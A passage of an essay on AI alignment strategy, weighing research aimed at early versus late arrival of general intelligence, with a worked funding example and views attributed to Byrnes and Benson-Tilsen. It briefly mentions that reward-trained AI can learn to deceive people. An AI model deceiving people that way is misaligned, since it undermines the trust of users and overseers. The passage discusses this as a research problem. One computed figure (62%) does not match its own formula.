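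Theorists who start early risk preparing for the wrong system. Work on brain-like rewards might be of little use if the missing capability turned out to be a better memory for language models. But theory costs much less than training large models, and some of it would help in either case. For example, any AI that learns from rewards needs rewards that don't teach it to deceive people, which is already a problem for language models.

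Studying the brain closely could also help someone find the missing algorithm. Byrnes says that inventing the next kind of AI is part of the problem, no matter how safe its inventors say it will be. Researchers who share this view have to decide what to publish, and they can't always tell whether a result will be more useful for alignment or for building the AI.

### Which decade to work for

Benson-Tilsen wants more people to do work that will pay off in 20 or 50 years. He doesn't object to work aimed at nearer dates, but he thinks funders would neglect the distant ones even if they all agreed on the correct probabilities. Each funder supports the projects it considers most important. If the most likely dates are near, every funder picks projects that help soon, and a project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets no money. People then stop proposing such projects, so funders see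 no good ones to support.

An invented example shows how preparing only for the more likely date can lower the overall chance of success. Suppose there is a 70% chance that general intelligence comes early and a 30% chance that it comes late. Ten funders can each pay for one project, and each project has a 20% chance of solving the problem if general intelligence comes at the date the project was designed for, and no chance otherwise. A funder who ignores the others will choose a project for the early date, because it has a 14% chance of succeeding, compared with 6% for a project for the late date. If all ten do this, the overall chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 62%. If three of them switch to the late date, it rises to 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³), or 70%.

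The strongest consideration on the other side is that future researchers can still do the later work. If general intelligence is 30 years away, researchers in 2040 will have better tools, a clearer idea of the problem and probably a lot of help from AI. If it is three years away, only the people working now can do anything about it. Researchers who work on near dates can also find out sooner whether their approach is working. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic and Alexander's 25% both strengthen this case.

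This reasoning holds for projects that more money or more assistants can speed up later, such as testing and security. It is much less convincing for projects that take a fixed number of years no matter how many people work on them. Benson-Tilsen thinks conceptual progress is mostly of this kind, because each insight depends on the one before. If alignment needs four such insights and each takes five years, the work has to start almost immediately to finish by 2047.

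He also points out that people differ in what they can contribute. He believes nobody will solve alignment in time if general intelligence comes within five years. He advises people who have no useful way to help with an early arrival to work on a later one instead of worrying, and one can accept this advice without sharing his belief. An engineer who is good at monitoring today's agents and a theorist who needs ten years to develop an idea should probably make different choices, even if they agree on all the probabilities.

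Byrnes thinks that whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away makes little difference to what people should do, because either date calls for urgent planning. People already plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement. But the date does matter for some projects, such as enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment, which is one of Benson-Tilsen's two main suggestions. If that took 25 years to produce its first researchers, Alexander's formula would give a 26% chance that no new advance as big as the transformer had arrived by then, and a 39% chance that none as big as deep learning had.
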